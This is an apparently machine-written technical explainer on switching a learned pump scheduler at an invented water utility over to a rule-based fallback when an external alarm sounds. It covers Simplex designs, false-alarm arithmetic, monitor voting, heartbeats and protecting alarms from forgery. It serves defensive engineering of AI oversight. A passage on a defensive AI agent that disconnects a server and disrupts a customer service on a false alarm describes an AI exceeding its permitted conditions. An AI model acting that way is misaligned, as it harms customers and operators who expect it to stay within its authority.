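# Switching an AI component off when an outside alarm sounds, falling back to rules, and switching it back on

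## What reversion to rules is and which parts it needs

Reversion to rules is a method of keeping equipment under control when the machine-learning system that normally runs it has failed, or when someone is using that system for a purpose its operator does not permit. Engineers write a simpler controller that follows explicit rules and keep it in reserve. When a warning arrives from outside the learned system, the simpler controller takes over. People switch the learned system back on only after they have found and removed the cause.

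Suppose a city water utility pumps treated water into a hilltop tank, which feeds the city by gravity. A learned scheduler sets the pump speeds every five minutes. Its designers trained it on several years of data on demand, tank levels and electricity prices, and it saves money by filling the tank when power is cheap. The utility keeps a much older rule in reserve, which starts a pump when the tank falls below 40% full and stops it when the tank reaches 80%. Between those levels, the pump stays on if it was already running and off if it was idle.

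At two in the morning, an intruder logs in with a contractor's account and lowers the scheduler's target tank level from 75% to 10%. The tank is 62% full, so the scheduler stops the pumps, as designed, and the level begins to fall. Nothing has broken, and no single command looks odd, because the pumps stop on most nights anyway. But the utility also runs a security monitor, a separate program that watches the control network, and it reports that someone is issuing commands through the scheduler.

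In response to that report, the utility's equipment stops accepting the scheduler's speeds and starts accepting the old rule's commands. The tank is at 62%, so the rule leaves the pumps off. A few hours later the level falls to 40%, and a pump starts and runs until it is back at 80%. Residents notice nothing, but the utility pays more for electricity because the rule ignores price. Meanwhile, staff close the contractor's account, restore the setting and look for anything else the intruder may have altered, including the scheduler's software and the data it learns from. They then let the scheduler calculate pump speeds for some days without applying them, and compare its choices with what they would expect. When they are satisfied, they let it control the pumps for a few quiet hours a day, and later for the whole day.

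Some real utilities had to do something similar by hand in July 2026, when hackers attacked water systems in several US states. They issued boil-water notices, took systems offline and switched to manual mode, according to Lyngaas (2026), *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 100 targeted water systems that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. The attackers targeted internet-connected programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that start pumps and open valves. The attacks are a reason to have a fallback, but a rule like the invented utility's would normally run on the same kind of controller, so attackers could target the fallback too.

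### The parts

The *learned component* is the part whose behaviour comes from training on data, here the scheduler. Papers also call it the advanced, high-performance or untrusted controller. "Untrusted" means unverified and does not imply that anyone has seen it misbehave. In *S3A*, a paper on protecting industrial controllers from malware, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) explain that designers use unverified controllers because controllers for anything beyond the simplest plant tend to be too complex to verify, especially when they must also perform well.

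The *rule-based fallback* is the simpler system that takes over, which other papers call the baseline, safety or high-assurance controller. It can do the learned component's job less well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires it to be a simple and verified means of keeping the system safe or making it safe again. The 40% and 80% rule cannot plan for the morning peak or take advantage of cheap power, but an engineer needs only an afternoon to work through every case the rule will ever be applied to.

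Water is an easy case because a level gauge gives the fallback all the information it needs. A self-driving car has no equivalent gauge. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) notes that when a machine depends on cameras, it is often hard to design a simple controller that doesn't use machine learning.

An *external alarm* is a signal from outside the learned component that the component has failed, is failing, or is being misused. It may come from a security monitor, a sensor on the plant, or an operator who has seen something wrong.

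The *switch* is the small trusted part that decides which system's commands reach the equipment; papers often call it the decision module. According to Mohan and colleagues, the plant stays safe even if malware infects the learned side, as long as the fallback and the switch are correct. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that designers have to work out the switching rule separately for each system.

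### The operating states

The hypothetical utility went through five states that night and over the following days. A *reversion* transfers control from the scheduler to the rule, and a *reinstatement* transfers it back.

| State | Whose commands reach the pumps | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Learned control | The scheduler's | An external alarm starts the handover |
| Handover | The switch blocks the scheduler and connects the fallback | The fallback confirms that it has the pumps, and fallback control begins |
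| Fallback control | The fallback's | Staff find and remove the cause, and checking begins |
| Checking | The fallback's; the scheduler's choices go only into a log | The scheduler passes its checks and a responsible person approves a staged return; a bad result sends it back to fallback control |
| Staged return | The scheduler's during agreed hours, the fallback's otherwise | An agreed period without trouble restores learned control; a new alarm starts another handover |

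One alarm is enough to take the pumps out of the scheduler's control, but the scheduler can return only after the cause has been removed, a check has been passed and somebody has approved. The table does not list the alarm going quiet as a reason to switch the scheduler back on, because the intruder may only have logged off for the night. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act on the physical world, likewise recommends resuming operation only after the condition is resolved and authority is renewed.

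Handover needs a state of its own, however brief it is, because the pumps can end up with no controller during it. If the switch cuts off the scheduler and the fallback never starts, the tank drains with neither one running the pumps. The survey's remedy is to make every transfer of authority explicit, with a record of who or what had control, when that changed, on what information, and whether the recipient took over.

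A reversion can also happen when nothing is wrong with the learned component. Such a *spurious reversion* wastes some electricity and staff time at the invented utility. The losses could be much larger in other plants, which is why a very sensitive alarm is a poor choice.

### Why the alarm comes from outside

A component that has gone wrong can't be relied on to report its own condition. The best-known industrial case, which involved no machine learning, is Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed the controllers that set the speed of electric motors. In one sequence that Mohan and colleagues recount, it repeatedly drove a motor's frequency to 1,410 hertz, then to 2, then to 1,604, when the normal range was 807 to 1,210. The operators' information, supposedly from those same controllers, showed everything working correctly, and the worm may have gone unnoticed for months.

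Even without an attacker, failures in learned components can be hard to detect. Many of these components produce a *confidence score*, a number for how sure the model is of its output, and a low score could be used as the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence, so the raw score cannot be relied on to detect failures. In the invented utility, the score would have been useless for another reason. The sensor readings that night were ordinary and 10% was a setting the scheduler accepted, so its confidence score would probably have been high.

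Keeping a monitor independent of the component also has a drawback. Ferreira and colleagues note that a monitor with access only to a neural network's inputs will struggle to predict which of them the network will get wrong. They also describe external monitors that read the network's inner layers or outputs, which can catch errors that an input check would miss. A utility might therefore record and review the scheduler's confidence, but it should not let a good score overrule the security monitor.

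An alarm can also work from outside the component by monitoring the plant, which was the usual method for a long time. In switching designs before the work of Mohan and colleagues, the physical state of the plant alone determined when the fallback took over. They added a signal from trusted hardware that measures how long the control program takes to run, since foreign code tends to change the timing. At the water utility, a switch that monitored only the tank might have waited until the level was dangerously low, whereas the security monitor raised its alarm at 62%.

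### Correcting commands, stopping the machine, or changing the controller

Reversion is similar to two other methods, the filter and the shutdown. A *filter* leaves the learned component in control and corrects its commands one at a time. If the scheduler output a pump speed above the motor's limit, a filter would lower it to the limit before passing it on.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), who work on mobile robots, see drawbacks in both filters and switching designs. Filters need to solve an optimisation problem while the machine runs, and they introduce chattering, a rapid fluctuation in the commands. A switching design avoids that, but it lets the learned component act freely only in situations from which engineers can certify that the fallback will recover.

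Misuse strengthens the case for switching. A good filter on the invented utility's pumps might refuse every command that would take the tank below 40%, so the city would keep its water. But the intruder could still run the pumps within that limit, wearing out the motors with needless starts or buying power when it is most expensive. Reversion takes all control of the pumps away from the intruder. Engineers can also combine filtering with reversion. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes a gate that admits, modifies or rejects each proposed action, and hands control to a certified fallback when it rejects one.

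A *shutdown* cuts off the learned component's commands without replacing them. This is the right response for many machines. A robot arm that is bolted to a factory floor and holding nothing dangerous can stop, and the owner loses some production. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it goes to a harmless state when it fails. A city's water supply has no such state, because hospitals, kitchens and fire hydrants keep drawing on the tank after the pumps stop. It has to be *fail-operational*, which means it keeps delivering its service after a failure.

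*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) compared existing definitions of these terms and found overlaps and contradictions. Some definitions require a fail-operational system to keep its full performance, while others, including that of the real-time systems researcher Hermann Kopetz, require only a minimal level of service. Reversion fits the weaker sense, since the invented utility's rule delivers water but does not do so cheaply. Kopetz also points out that the safe state is a condition of the thing being controlled, so shutting down the scheduler cleanly does not by itself make the tank safe.

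Whether stopping is harmless can depend on what the machine is doing at the time, as well as on the machine itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot that is balancing and one that is holding a hot or fragile object. Ferreira and colleagues make the same objection to emergency braking on a motorway, and add that handing the car back to its driver is hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction.

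Automatic shutdown is an older idea than reversion to rules. Nuclear engineers call it a trip or a scram, and *Scram* (NRC, 2007), a glossary entry by the US nuclear regulator, traces the second word to the first reactor, in Chicago. Reversion grew out of work in the 1990s on upgrading control systems without stopping them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented the Simplex architecture, which was designed to tolerate errors in newly installed software. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Engineers have since used the pattern in aircraft and spacecraft control, as *GURU* (2026) recounts.

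### Failure and misuse

A learned component *fails* when it does its job badly. The invented scheduler would fail if a new housing estate changed the pattern of demand and it began to let the tank run low every evening. *Misuse* occurs when someone, authorised or not, uses the component for a purpose or in a way that its operator does not permit, and it can happen even when the component is working perfectly. Examples are the intruder and a manager who is allowed to log in but quietly lowers the tank's reserve to reduce the month's electricity bill.

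An attack and an unintentional anomaly can look alike from the control room. Mohan and colleagues describe a former worker in Australia who used stolen equipment to send radio commands to sewage facilities he had helped install. The incidents caused considerable environmental damage, but at first they looked like unintentional anomalies, and it took a lot of analysis to establish that a person was behind them.

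The switch can treat failure and misuse alike, because in either case the learned component should lose control of the pumps. The work that follows is different. After a failure, engineers retrain or repair the component and test whether it now performs well. That test proves little after misuse, since the invented scheduler would have passed it while the intruder was emptying the tank. Staff have to find out who had access, close it off and confirm that nobody has altered the component. They also have to check that the contractor's account could not reach the fallback. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian cybersecurity centre, also distinguish the two in their joint guidance on AI in industrial control, which says the response plan needs steps for both malicious activity against an AI system and failure of an AI system.

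Some attacks belong under both headings. Ferreira and colleagues describe adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to make a model fail with high confidence. For example, black lines painted on a road can make a car's vision system see a lane that is not there. If somebody tampered with the invented utility's demand readings in this way, the scheduler would make real mistakes that the attacker intended. The utility would need to retrain the scheduler, which the same trick could otherwise still fool, and also close the attacker's access to prevent further attempts.

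## The alarm: who raises it, when to act on it and how to protect it

The invented utility's security monitor raised its alarm while the hilltop tank was still 62% full, which left hours to act. An alarm from another source might have come too late, pointed to the wrong cause or been false. False alarms usually far outnumber real ones.

### Where alarms come from

The security monitor is an *intrusion detection system*, a program that looks for signs of an attacker on a network or computer. Some search for patterns known from earlier attacks. Others learn normal behaviour and compare new observations with it, as Javed, Felemban and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Partition-Driven Integrated Security Architecture for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Either kind can raise an alarm within seconds and may be able to identify the account or machine involved.

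Alarms also miss attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security centre of a US supercomputing facility that had kept reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years. Staff detected 66% of the attacks on the same day. The researchers also had the network alerts from the time for 11 of the attacks, and 4 of those could not have been detected from the alerts.

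Even same-day detection can be too slow for a water tank. The invented tank fell from 62% to 40% in only a few hours, so it could have reached the intruder's 10% the same day. The SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) describes a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals, in which nearly half of incidents were detected within 24 hours. *BALLAST* (2026), a paper on defending industrial controllers, cites a review by Yin and Varga which found that most detection models are designed for accuracy or quick classification and don't account for how much time is left to prevent physical damage. Delay also gives an attacker time to spread. Javed and colleagues note that if an attacker moves between components faster than the detector can follow, the response never catches up. At the invented utility, an alarm about the scheduler would be much less useful if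 the intruder had already reached the fallback.

A sensor on the plant, such as a second level gauge that the scheduler does not use, can catch trouble that no security program would recognise. But it reveals little about the cause, since a tank may be low because of an intruder, a burst main or a failed pump. It is also slow, because the water level has to fall first. Some monitors respond sooner by checking whether the readings match what the equipment is doing. *SRLR* (2025) describes one that works out the rules linking a plant's pumps, valves and sensors, and raises an alarm when the plant departs from them. In one test it responded as soon as a pump started, before the pipe had burst. The test data still labelled that moment as normal, so the early warning was counted as a false alarm. Such a monitor can go wrong if the readings it depends on are corrupted.

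Operators have information that instruments do not record, for example that a contractor is due to work on the pumps that night. But they are slower than instruments, especially at night, and their screens can mislead them, as Stuxnet showed. Investigation takes even longer, so a utility cannot wait for a full explanation before it reverts to rules. At the supercomputing centre, 65% of the attacks needed more than one analyst, and the work after an attack took 53 days on average.

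Sometimes the warning comes from outside the organisation. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that the security company investigated during 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outside body in 34% and heard from the attacker in 14%. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before the victim found out. High-tech and financial firms were the most frequent targets, so the figures for pumping stations may differ.

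The vendor of the invented scheduler might discover that one version mishandles holiday demand. The vendor could identify the faulty component exactly but would not know whether this particular tank was in trouble. A government agency can see attacks across many utilities but usually knows even less about any one tank. Both kinds of warning may be reliable, but they tend to take days rather than seconds to arrive, often by email or phone. It makes sense to send them to a person who confirms the sender and then starts the reversion by hand.

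### What the message should contain

An operator who sees only an "AI fault" light would still lack most of the information needed to respond. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists what anyone ordering an AI system to stop needs to know: where the incident comes from, the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who controls that measure, how to reach them and how to check that the measure worked. Some policy proposals would let officials give such orders, but the same information is useful inside a single utility. Javed and colleagues assume that a detector can report the type of attack, when it started, when it was detected and which components the attacker has compromised.

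The invented utility's alarm might look like this:

| Field | Content that night | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Pump scheduler, hilltop tank | The switch disconnects the scheduler and leaves other equipment alone |
| Failure or misuse | Misuse: commands from a contractor's account with no work booked | Security staff start the investigation, with the scheduler's engineers in support |
| Severity | High: the target level is below the permitted minimum | The switch acts at once, without waiting for more evidence |
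| Time | Began 02:00, detected 02:04 | Staff know which period to examine |
| Sender | Security monitor, message number 4,812 | The switch can check that the message is genuine and new |
| Required action | Revert to the fallback | The switch needs no further instructions |

The alarm should include the starting time, which staff need later even though the switch does not. The recovery method of Javed and colleagues begins with the compromised component and traces every other component that has communicated with it since the attack started. If the alarm gave only the detection time, the search would miss anything the intruder did in the first four minutes. Some fields will be uncertain, and "cause unknown" is a better entry than a guess, since the switch can revert whether the cause is failure or misuse.

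The required action should be as narrow as the incident allows. Feldgoise and colleagues compare disconnecting one chip with disconnecting a whole data centre, which causes more disruption. At the invented utility, the narrow action is to remove the scheduler's control of the pumps. The broad one is to shut down the control network, which could also disable the fallback.

### How many alarms are real

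Suppose the invented utility has one real incident every 1,000 days. Its monitor catches 95% of incidents and has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on any quiet day. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the utility will have 10 incidents, and the monitor will catch about 9.5 of them. On the 9,990 quiet days it will raise about 100 false alarms. So only about 9% of its alarms are real, even though the monitor is right on 99% of days.

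Let *p* be the chance of an incident on a given day, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Because *p* is so small, the false-alarm rate affects this share far more than the detection rate does. Perfect detection would raise the share only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting false alarms to one in every 1,000 days without an incident would raise it to 49%.

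*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this arithmetic to computer security. Its example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusive record and wrongly flagged one innocent record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 instead, only 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to the alarms at that rate.

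A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing what is being counted. *SRLR* reports a rate of 0.0068, lower than the invented monitor's 1%. A monitor that checked every five minutes, with a rate of 0.0068 per check, would still produce about two false positives a day. These might not be two separate alarms, because the false positives in *SRLR* include runs of readings from a single event.

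The problem is much worse in real security centres than at the invented utility. The centre that Yang and colleagues studied received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were related to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were what the researchers call *benign triggers*, in which the detector correctly recognised the activity it was looking for, but someone had a legitimate reason for it. A better detector would not remove these, because ruling them out requires information about the organisation that the detector lacks.

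The usual remedy is an exclusion, a rule that makes the detector ignore a particular activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studies how these rules accumulate and persist. An exclusion can hide a real intrusion. If contractors often worked on the invented utility's pumps at night, staff might tire of the alarms and exclude the contractor's account. The monitor would then have missed the intruder. A safer rule would exclude the account only during booked work and expire when the work ended.

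Reverting on every alarm can be worthwhile for the utility even when few alarms are real. There are about 10.5 false alarms for each real one, so reverting every time is worthwhile if an unanswered incident costs more than 10.5 times as much as reverting on a false alarm. An empty tank would surely cost a city more than ten nights of full-price electricity.

The sum may give a different result for other plants. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, note that a false trip can cause lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during the restart. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, adds that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust, and that operators may then bypass the protection, sometimes permanently. This effect is difficult to include in the sum, because a monitor that has been bypassed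 no longer protects the plant.

### Making monitors vote

Engineers can reduce false alarms by adding a second monitor and reverting only when both raise an alarm. Suppose each monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet days and detects 95% of real incidents. If the two are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same day about once in 10,000 quiet days, and both will detect about 90% of real incidents. Reverting when either monitor raises an alarm catches nearly every incident but doubles the false alarms. With three monitors, the system can revert when at least two raise an alarm.

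| Rule for reverting | Real incidents caught, out of 10 | False alarms in 10,000 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Both of two | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |
| Either of two | 9.98 | 199 | 5% |
| Any two of three | 9.9 | 3 | 77% |

The best rule depends on how much worse a missed incident is than a spurious reversion. Moving from "both" to "either" prevents 0.95 missed incidents over the 10,000 days but adds about 198 spurious reversions, so it is worthwhile only if a missed incident is more than about 208 times as bad as a spurious reversion.

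"Either" therefore suits the invented utility if a dry tank would be a disaster and the fallback costs little to run. "Both" suits a plant where an unnecessary change of controller is itself dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give two examples of equipment acting when it should not: an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, and a valve that closes by mistake on the outlet of an oil separator.

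Majority voting gets most of the benefit of both rules. On the figures above, it is better than "both" once a missed incident is more than about twice as bad as a spurious reversion, and it stays better than "either" until a missed incident is more than about 4,100 times as bad. These comparisons leave out the price of the third monitor. According to the slides, a group of *n* devices of which *k* must agree still works if *n* − *k* fail to respond, and does not trip falsely if *k* − 1 raise a false alarm. Two out of three can therefore tolerate one error of each kind. Ye's worked example uses three pressure sensors in this way to close a pipeline when the pressure reaches 48 bar.

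Voting also affects speed, because when both monitors must agree, the switch has to wait for the slower one. On the night of the intrusion, a level gauge set to raise an alarm at 30% would have delayed the response to the security monitor's warning until the tank had lost more than half its water.

### When monitors are not independent

The figures in the table assume that the two monitors' errors are independent. Real monitors often share a power supply, a network, a clock or a supplier. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables two parts meant to back each other up. In a pair of monitors, one fault can also set off both alarms.

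Suppose that a tenth of each monitor's false alarms come from such a shared cause, perhaps maintenance work that disturbs both. Requiring both monitors to agree does not stop these. Over 10,000 days, about 11 false alarms now get through instead of 1, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 90% to about 46%.

The effect is larger for devices that seldom fail. Ye gives the rate of false trips for two devices that must agree as 2(1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ, where λ is the rate of false trips for one device, *T* is the average time needed to restore it, and β is the share of its failures that strike both devices together. Two sensors might each trip falsely 10 times in a million hours, or about once in 11 years, and take 24 hours to restore. If they were fully independent, they would cause a false trip together about once in 24,000 years. If 10% of their failures were shared, they would do so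 about once in 114 years. Almost all of that rate comes from the βλ term, and Ye notes that engineers can often ignore the rest of the formula. A better sensor then helps less than one that works on a different principle or runs on a different power supply.

Shared blind spots also lead to more missed incidents. If both monitors overlook the same attacks, the "either" rule catches 95% of incidents, the same as one monitor alone, instead of 99.75%. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about hospitals that use one AI model to check another. The second model often shares the first one's data and blind spots, so the paper recommends statistical monitoring and decision rules outside the model.

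But some monitors are too different to vote together. The invented utility's security monitor can detect a stolen account, and its level gauge can detect a tank running low. The gauge would not have confirmed the intrusion at 62%, and the security monitor would never confirm that the scheduler had misjudged demand. A rule that requires both alarms would catch far fewer than 90% of incidents. Monitors for different kinds of trouble should each be able to start a reversion, and only monitors for the same kind should vote together.

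### Acting in steps

An alarm can trigger a graded response instead of an immediate fallback to rules. Dai and colleagues describe one with three steps. When a signal crosses a threshold, the system narrows the range of actions open to the learned component. If the signal persists, the system falls back to a conservative policy, and if a high-risk state continues, a person must authorise what happens next. They treat setting the thresholds as a trade-off between missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of the people who review alarms. They also want each step logged with the state of the system, the trigger, the action and the reason.

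At the invented utility, a single odd reading could stop the scheduler from accepting a target level below 40%. Three in a row could trigger a reversion to rules. A clear report of misuse should trigger the reversion immediately, since limiting the target would leave the intruder in control of the pumps.

There is also evidence against escalating slowly. Mandiant measured the time between one group of attackers breaking into a network and a second group gaining access. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and Mandiant advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority warnings. This speed gives a plant with a cheap, dependable fallback a reason to revert on fairly weak evidence and investigate afterwards. When reverting is expensive, a temporary restriction is more attractive.

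In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) examine what can happen when an AI agent that defends a computer network acts on a false alarm. They borrow the idea of an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a self-driving car may drive itself. A defensive agent would likewise have a written list of the equipment it may act on, the times at which it may act, the data it may touch and the responses it may use. It would also be in one of four states. In the first, the advisory state, it proposes actions for a person to approve. In the second, it can take actions that staff can quickly undo. In the third, it can take high-impact actions that someone has authorised beforehand and will review afterwards. In the fourth, it is halted.

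In one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, staff are moving files in bulk with approval. An agent sees many files being renamed on an important server, which can be a sign of ransomware, so it disconnects the server, ends users' sessions and freezes an account that the server's software needs. This interrupts a service that customers use. In their audit, the records, the speed of human intervention and the ability to undo the action all pass, but the conditions under which the agent was permitted to act did not account for the bulk move. The scenario is an illustration with assumed results, so it does not show how often such mistakes occur.

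Their remedies are to return the agent to the advisory state when it lacks information about planned changes, and to require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything. If false alarms keep recurring on the same class of critical equipment, the agent loses its authority to act alone. Requiring two signs needs care because a bulk migration would probably set off any two indicators that both monitor files. Information about planned work addresses the cause more directly, and the invented utility could supply it by connecting its monitor to the maintenance calendar.

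### Alarms that stay on, and silence as an alarm

A simple alarm turns itself off when its trigger disappears, so the intruder at the hypothetical utility could return control of the pumps to the scheduler just by logging off. A *latched alarm* stays on until someone resets it. The utility should store the alarm's latched state in the switch, in memory that survives a power cut, so that restarting the equipment does not clear it.

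An alarm can also outlast its cause. In the *SRLR* tests, one alarm continued after a valve had closed, because the water level took time to return to normal. So whether an alarm is still sounding is poor evidence of whether its cause is still present. With a latch, someone has to reset the system after every spurious reversion. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that is about every 100 days with one monitor and about every 50 under the "either" rule. If a utility finds even this too frequent, it would do better to reduce its false alarms than to remove the latch.

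An alarm that depends on a message getting through has another weakness. If the monitor crashes or somebody cuts the cable, the switch receives nothing, just as it does when there is no problem. A *heartbeat* design avoids this ambiguity by having the monitor send a short "all well" message at regular intervals. The switch reverts if the messages stop. Mandiant similarly recommends that the system collecting security logs raise an alert when a log ends unexpectedly, since an attacker may have turned it off.

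The switch should not react to every missing heartbeat. Suppose the invented monitor sends one every 10 seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. Reverting after a single loss would cause about 86 spurious reversions a day. Waiting for three losses in a row would reduce that to about one every four months, but the switch would take 30 seconds instead of 10 to detect a dead monitor. The scheduler sets the pump speeds only every five minutes, so the extra 20 seconds do no harm. Losses on real networks tend to come in bursts, so three in a row, and the spurious reversions they cause, would be more frequent than this estimate.

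A heartbeat proves only that its sender is running and can reach the switch. A monitor that has stopped receiving data from the network might go on sending "all well" for weeks. It should send a heartbeat only after it has received fresh data and completed a check. The utility should also test the whole chain from time to time by raising a harmless practice alarm.

### Protecting the alarm

Anything that can take control of the pumps away from the scheduler is worth protecting. In *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, Kumar (2026) considers this problem for mobile phone networks, where learned models can help manage the radio link and a conventional method stays in reserve. His main observation is that the harm from a forged command depends on what the command does.

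If someone forges an order to fall back, the network loses the benefit of the learned model but ends up in a known state. Kumar calls this mainly a denial-of-benefit attack. A forged order to switch to another model can do more damage, because it may select a poor one from the operator's prepared set. The result can be worse still when a model in the phone compresses a report and a paired model in the network decompresses it. If a forged order changes only one of them, the network may no longer be able to decompress the report correctly.

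If the fallback is sound, a forged command to revert to it would mean some nights of more expensive electricity for the invented utility. But an attacker who had already tampered with the fallback would want the utility to use it. Repeated forgeries would also have the effect that Ye describes for false trips, and staff might start to bypass the alarm. So even the command that would do the least harm if forged needs protection.

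A blocked alarm can do more harm than a forged one. If the order to fall back never arrives, the learned component stays in control while the problem gets worse. In Kumar's simulations, even a delayed order was much less useful. He points out that checks against forgery don't help with blocking, since a switch cannot check a message it never receives.

The first protection against forgery is *authentication*, which lets the switch confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. In a common method, the monitor and the switch share a secret key. The monitor uses the key to calculate a short code from each message and sends the code with it. The switch repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Kumar regards this protection, which engineers call *integrity*, as the minimum to consider for such commands. Secrecy matters more for a report that contains sensitive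 measurements than for a short command that only selects a prepared option.

A genuine message can still cause harm if someone records it and sends it again later. Kumar therefore asks for *freshness*, meaning that each command is tied to one occasion. The alarm in the table above is numbered 4,812, and once the switch has accepted that alarm, it will reject any later message with the same number or a lower one. The authentication code must cover the number, and the switch must retain the number after a restart. Timestamps can also prevent such replays, but they depend on accurate clocks. In another *SecODD* scenario, clocks drift during maintenance and one-time login codes begin to fail. The defensive agent mistakes the failures for an attack and locks out legitimate users.

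Kumar notes that if an attacker falsifies the measurements a monitor uses, the network may issue an authentic but mistaken command. The utility therefore has to protect the path from the sensors to the monitor as well as the path from the monitor to the switch.

Engineers have to design protection and speed together. Kumar explains that the standards for current mobile networks protect control messages at one layer and give no integrity protection to the layers below it. A faster command sent through a lower layer would need its own protection. Plant engineers face a similar choice if they connect a monitor directly to the switch to avoid delays on the main network.

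The alarm should also control very little. At the invented utility, an alarm message can only move the pumps from the scheduler to the fallback. It cannot change the 40% and 80% limits, load a new version of the scheduler or return control to the scheduler. Those commands would do more damage if misused, so they should be sent by a separate route and require a named person's approval.

Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels through which a qualified operator can stop an AI agent. They also want every decision recorded in a store that the agent cannot rewrite, and they recommend a one-way connection to that store for high-impact uses. In a pumping station, the second channel could be a key switch on the wall, wired directly to the pump controls. The switch would still work if the network failed, and an intruder could use it only from inside the building.

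No protected message is certain to arrive, so the last defence is a fallback that each site can enter by itself. Kumar argues that a switch between models can reasonably wait for an acknowledgement from the other end, but local fallback should not, because a site may need it when communication has failed. If the invented utility had six pumping stations, each would have its own level gauge, timer and copy of the rule. A station that stopped receiving valid heartbeats would fall back to the rule on its own. A heartbeat with a wrong code would count as missing, so an error in the keys would cause a needless fallback rather than leave the switch unprotected.

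This means that one failed router in the shared network could needlessly put all six stations on the fallback within 30 seconds, and the latches would keep them there after the router was working again. The utility would have to be ready to run the whole city on the rule until staff had checked and reset each station.

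## Keeping the plant where the fallback can still save it

An external alarm can arrive at any moment, and the fallback has to cope with whatever condition the plant is in. The invented utility was lucky that its tank was 62% full on the night of the intrusion. Suppose instead that the scheduler had let the tank run down to 21% just before the morning peak, planning to refill it a little later. Even a flawless handover would have come too late, because the tank would have run too low during the several minutes the pumps need to start delivering water.

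The learned component must therefore never take the plant to a condition from which the fallback cannot rescue it. This limits what the component may do even in years when no alarm sounds. Since the component may be faulty or under an intruder's control, something else has to enforce the limit.

### How Simplex enforces the limit

The usual way to keep the plant recoverable is Simplex, the 1990s design from which reversion to rules grew. At each step, sensors measure the plant's condition, and the learned component and the fallback each calculate a command. The switch checks whether the plant is about to reach a condition the fallback could not recover it from. If so, the switch sends the fallback's command to the equipment. Otherwise it sends the learned component's command.

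Before engineers rely on this arrangement, they have to prove that the fallback keeps the plant safe starting from any condition in some region, and that the switch acts before the plant leaves that region. They don't have to prove anything about the learned component.

The guarantee also depends on the computer that runs the three parts. Mohan and colleagues recount that in early versions all three were application programs, so a fault in the operating system could disable the fallback along with the learned component. A later version, System-Level Simplex, moved the fallback and the switch to a separate chip. Researchers have applied Simplex to pacemakers and a fleet of remote-controlled cars. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes it for machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

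An external alarm is a second trigger for the switch. The limit on the plant's condition ensures that the fallback can control the plant safely whenever that alarm sounds.

### Why the edge of the safe set is too late

The *safe set* contains every plant condition that engineers will accept. Suppose the example tank must stay above 20% because below that level the pressure in the highest streets becomes too low. The safe set is then every level above 20%. The *recoverable set* contains the conditions from which the fallback could still keep the plant in the safe set if it took over now.

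Only some safe conditions are recoverable, though every recoverable condition is safe. A tank at 21% with its pumps idle is safe for the moment, but if demand is high, it will fall below 20% whatever the fallback does. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, explain that physical systems have inertia, so by the time the next condition is unsafe, it may be too late to correct it. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls confusing safe conditions with recoverable ones a common error in applied work.

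Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show the problem with a plant that has only three conditions, which we can call start, brink and failure. At the start, the fallback can hold the plant where it is, while the learned component would move it to the brink. From the brink, both controllers lead to failure. A switch that checks only whether the next condition is safe will let the learned component move the plant to the brink, because the brink itself is safe, and the fallback can then no longer prevent the failure.

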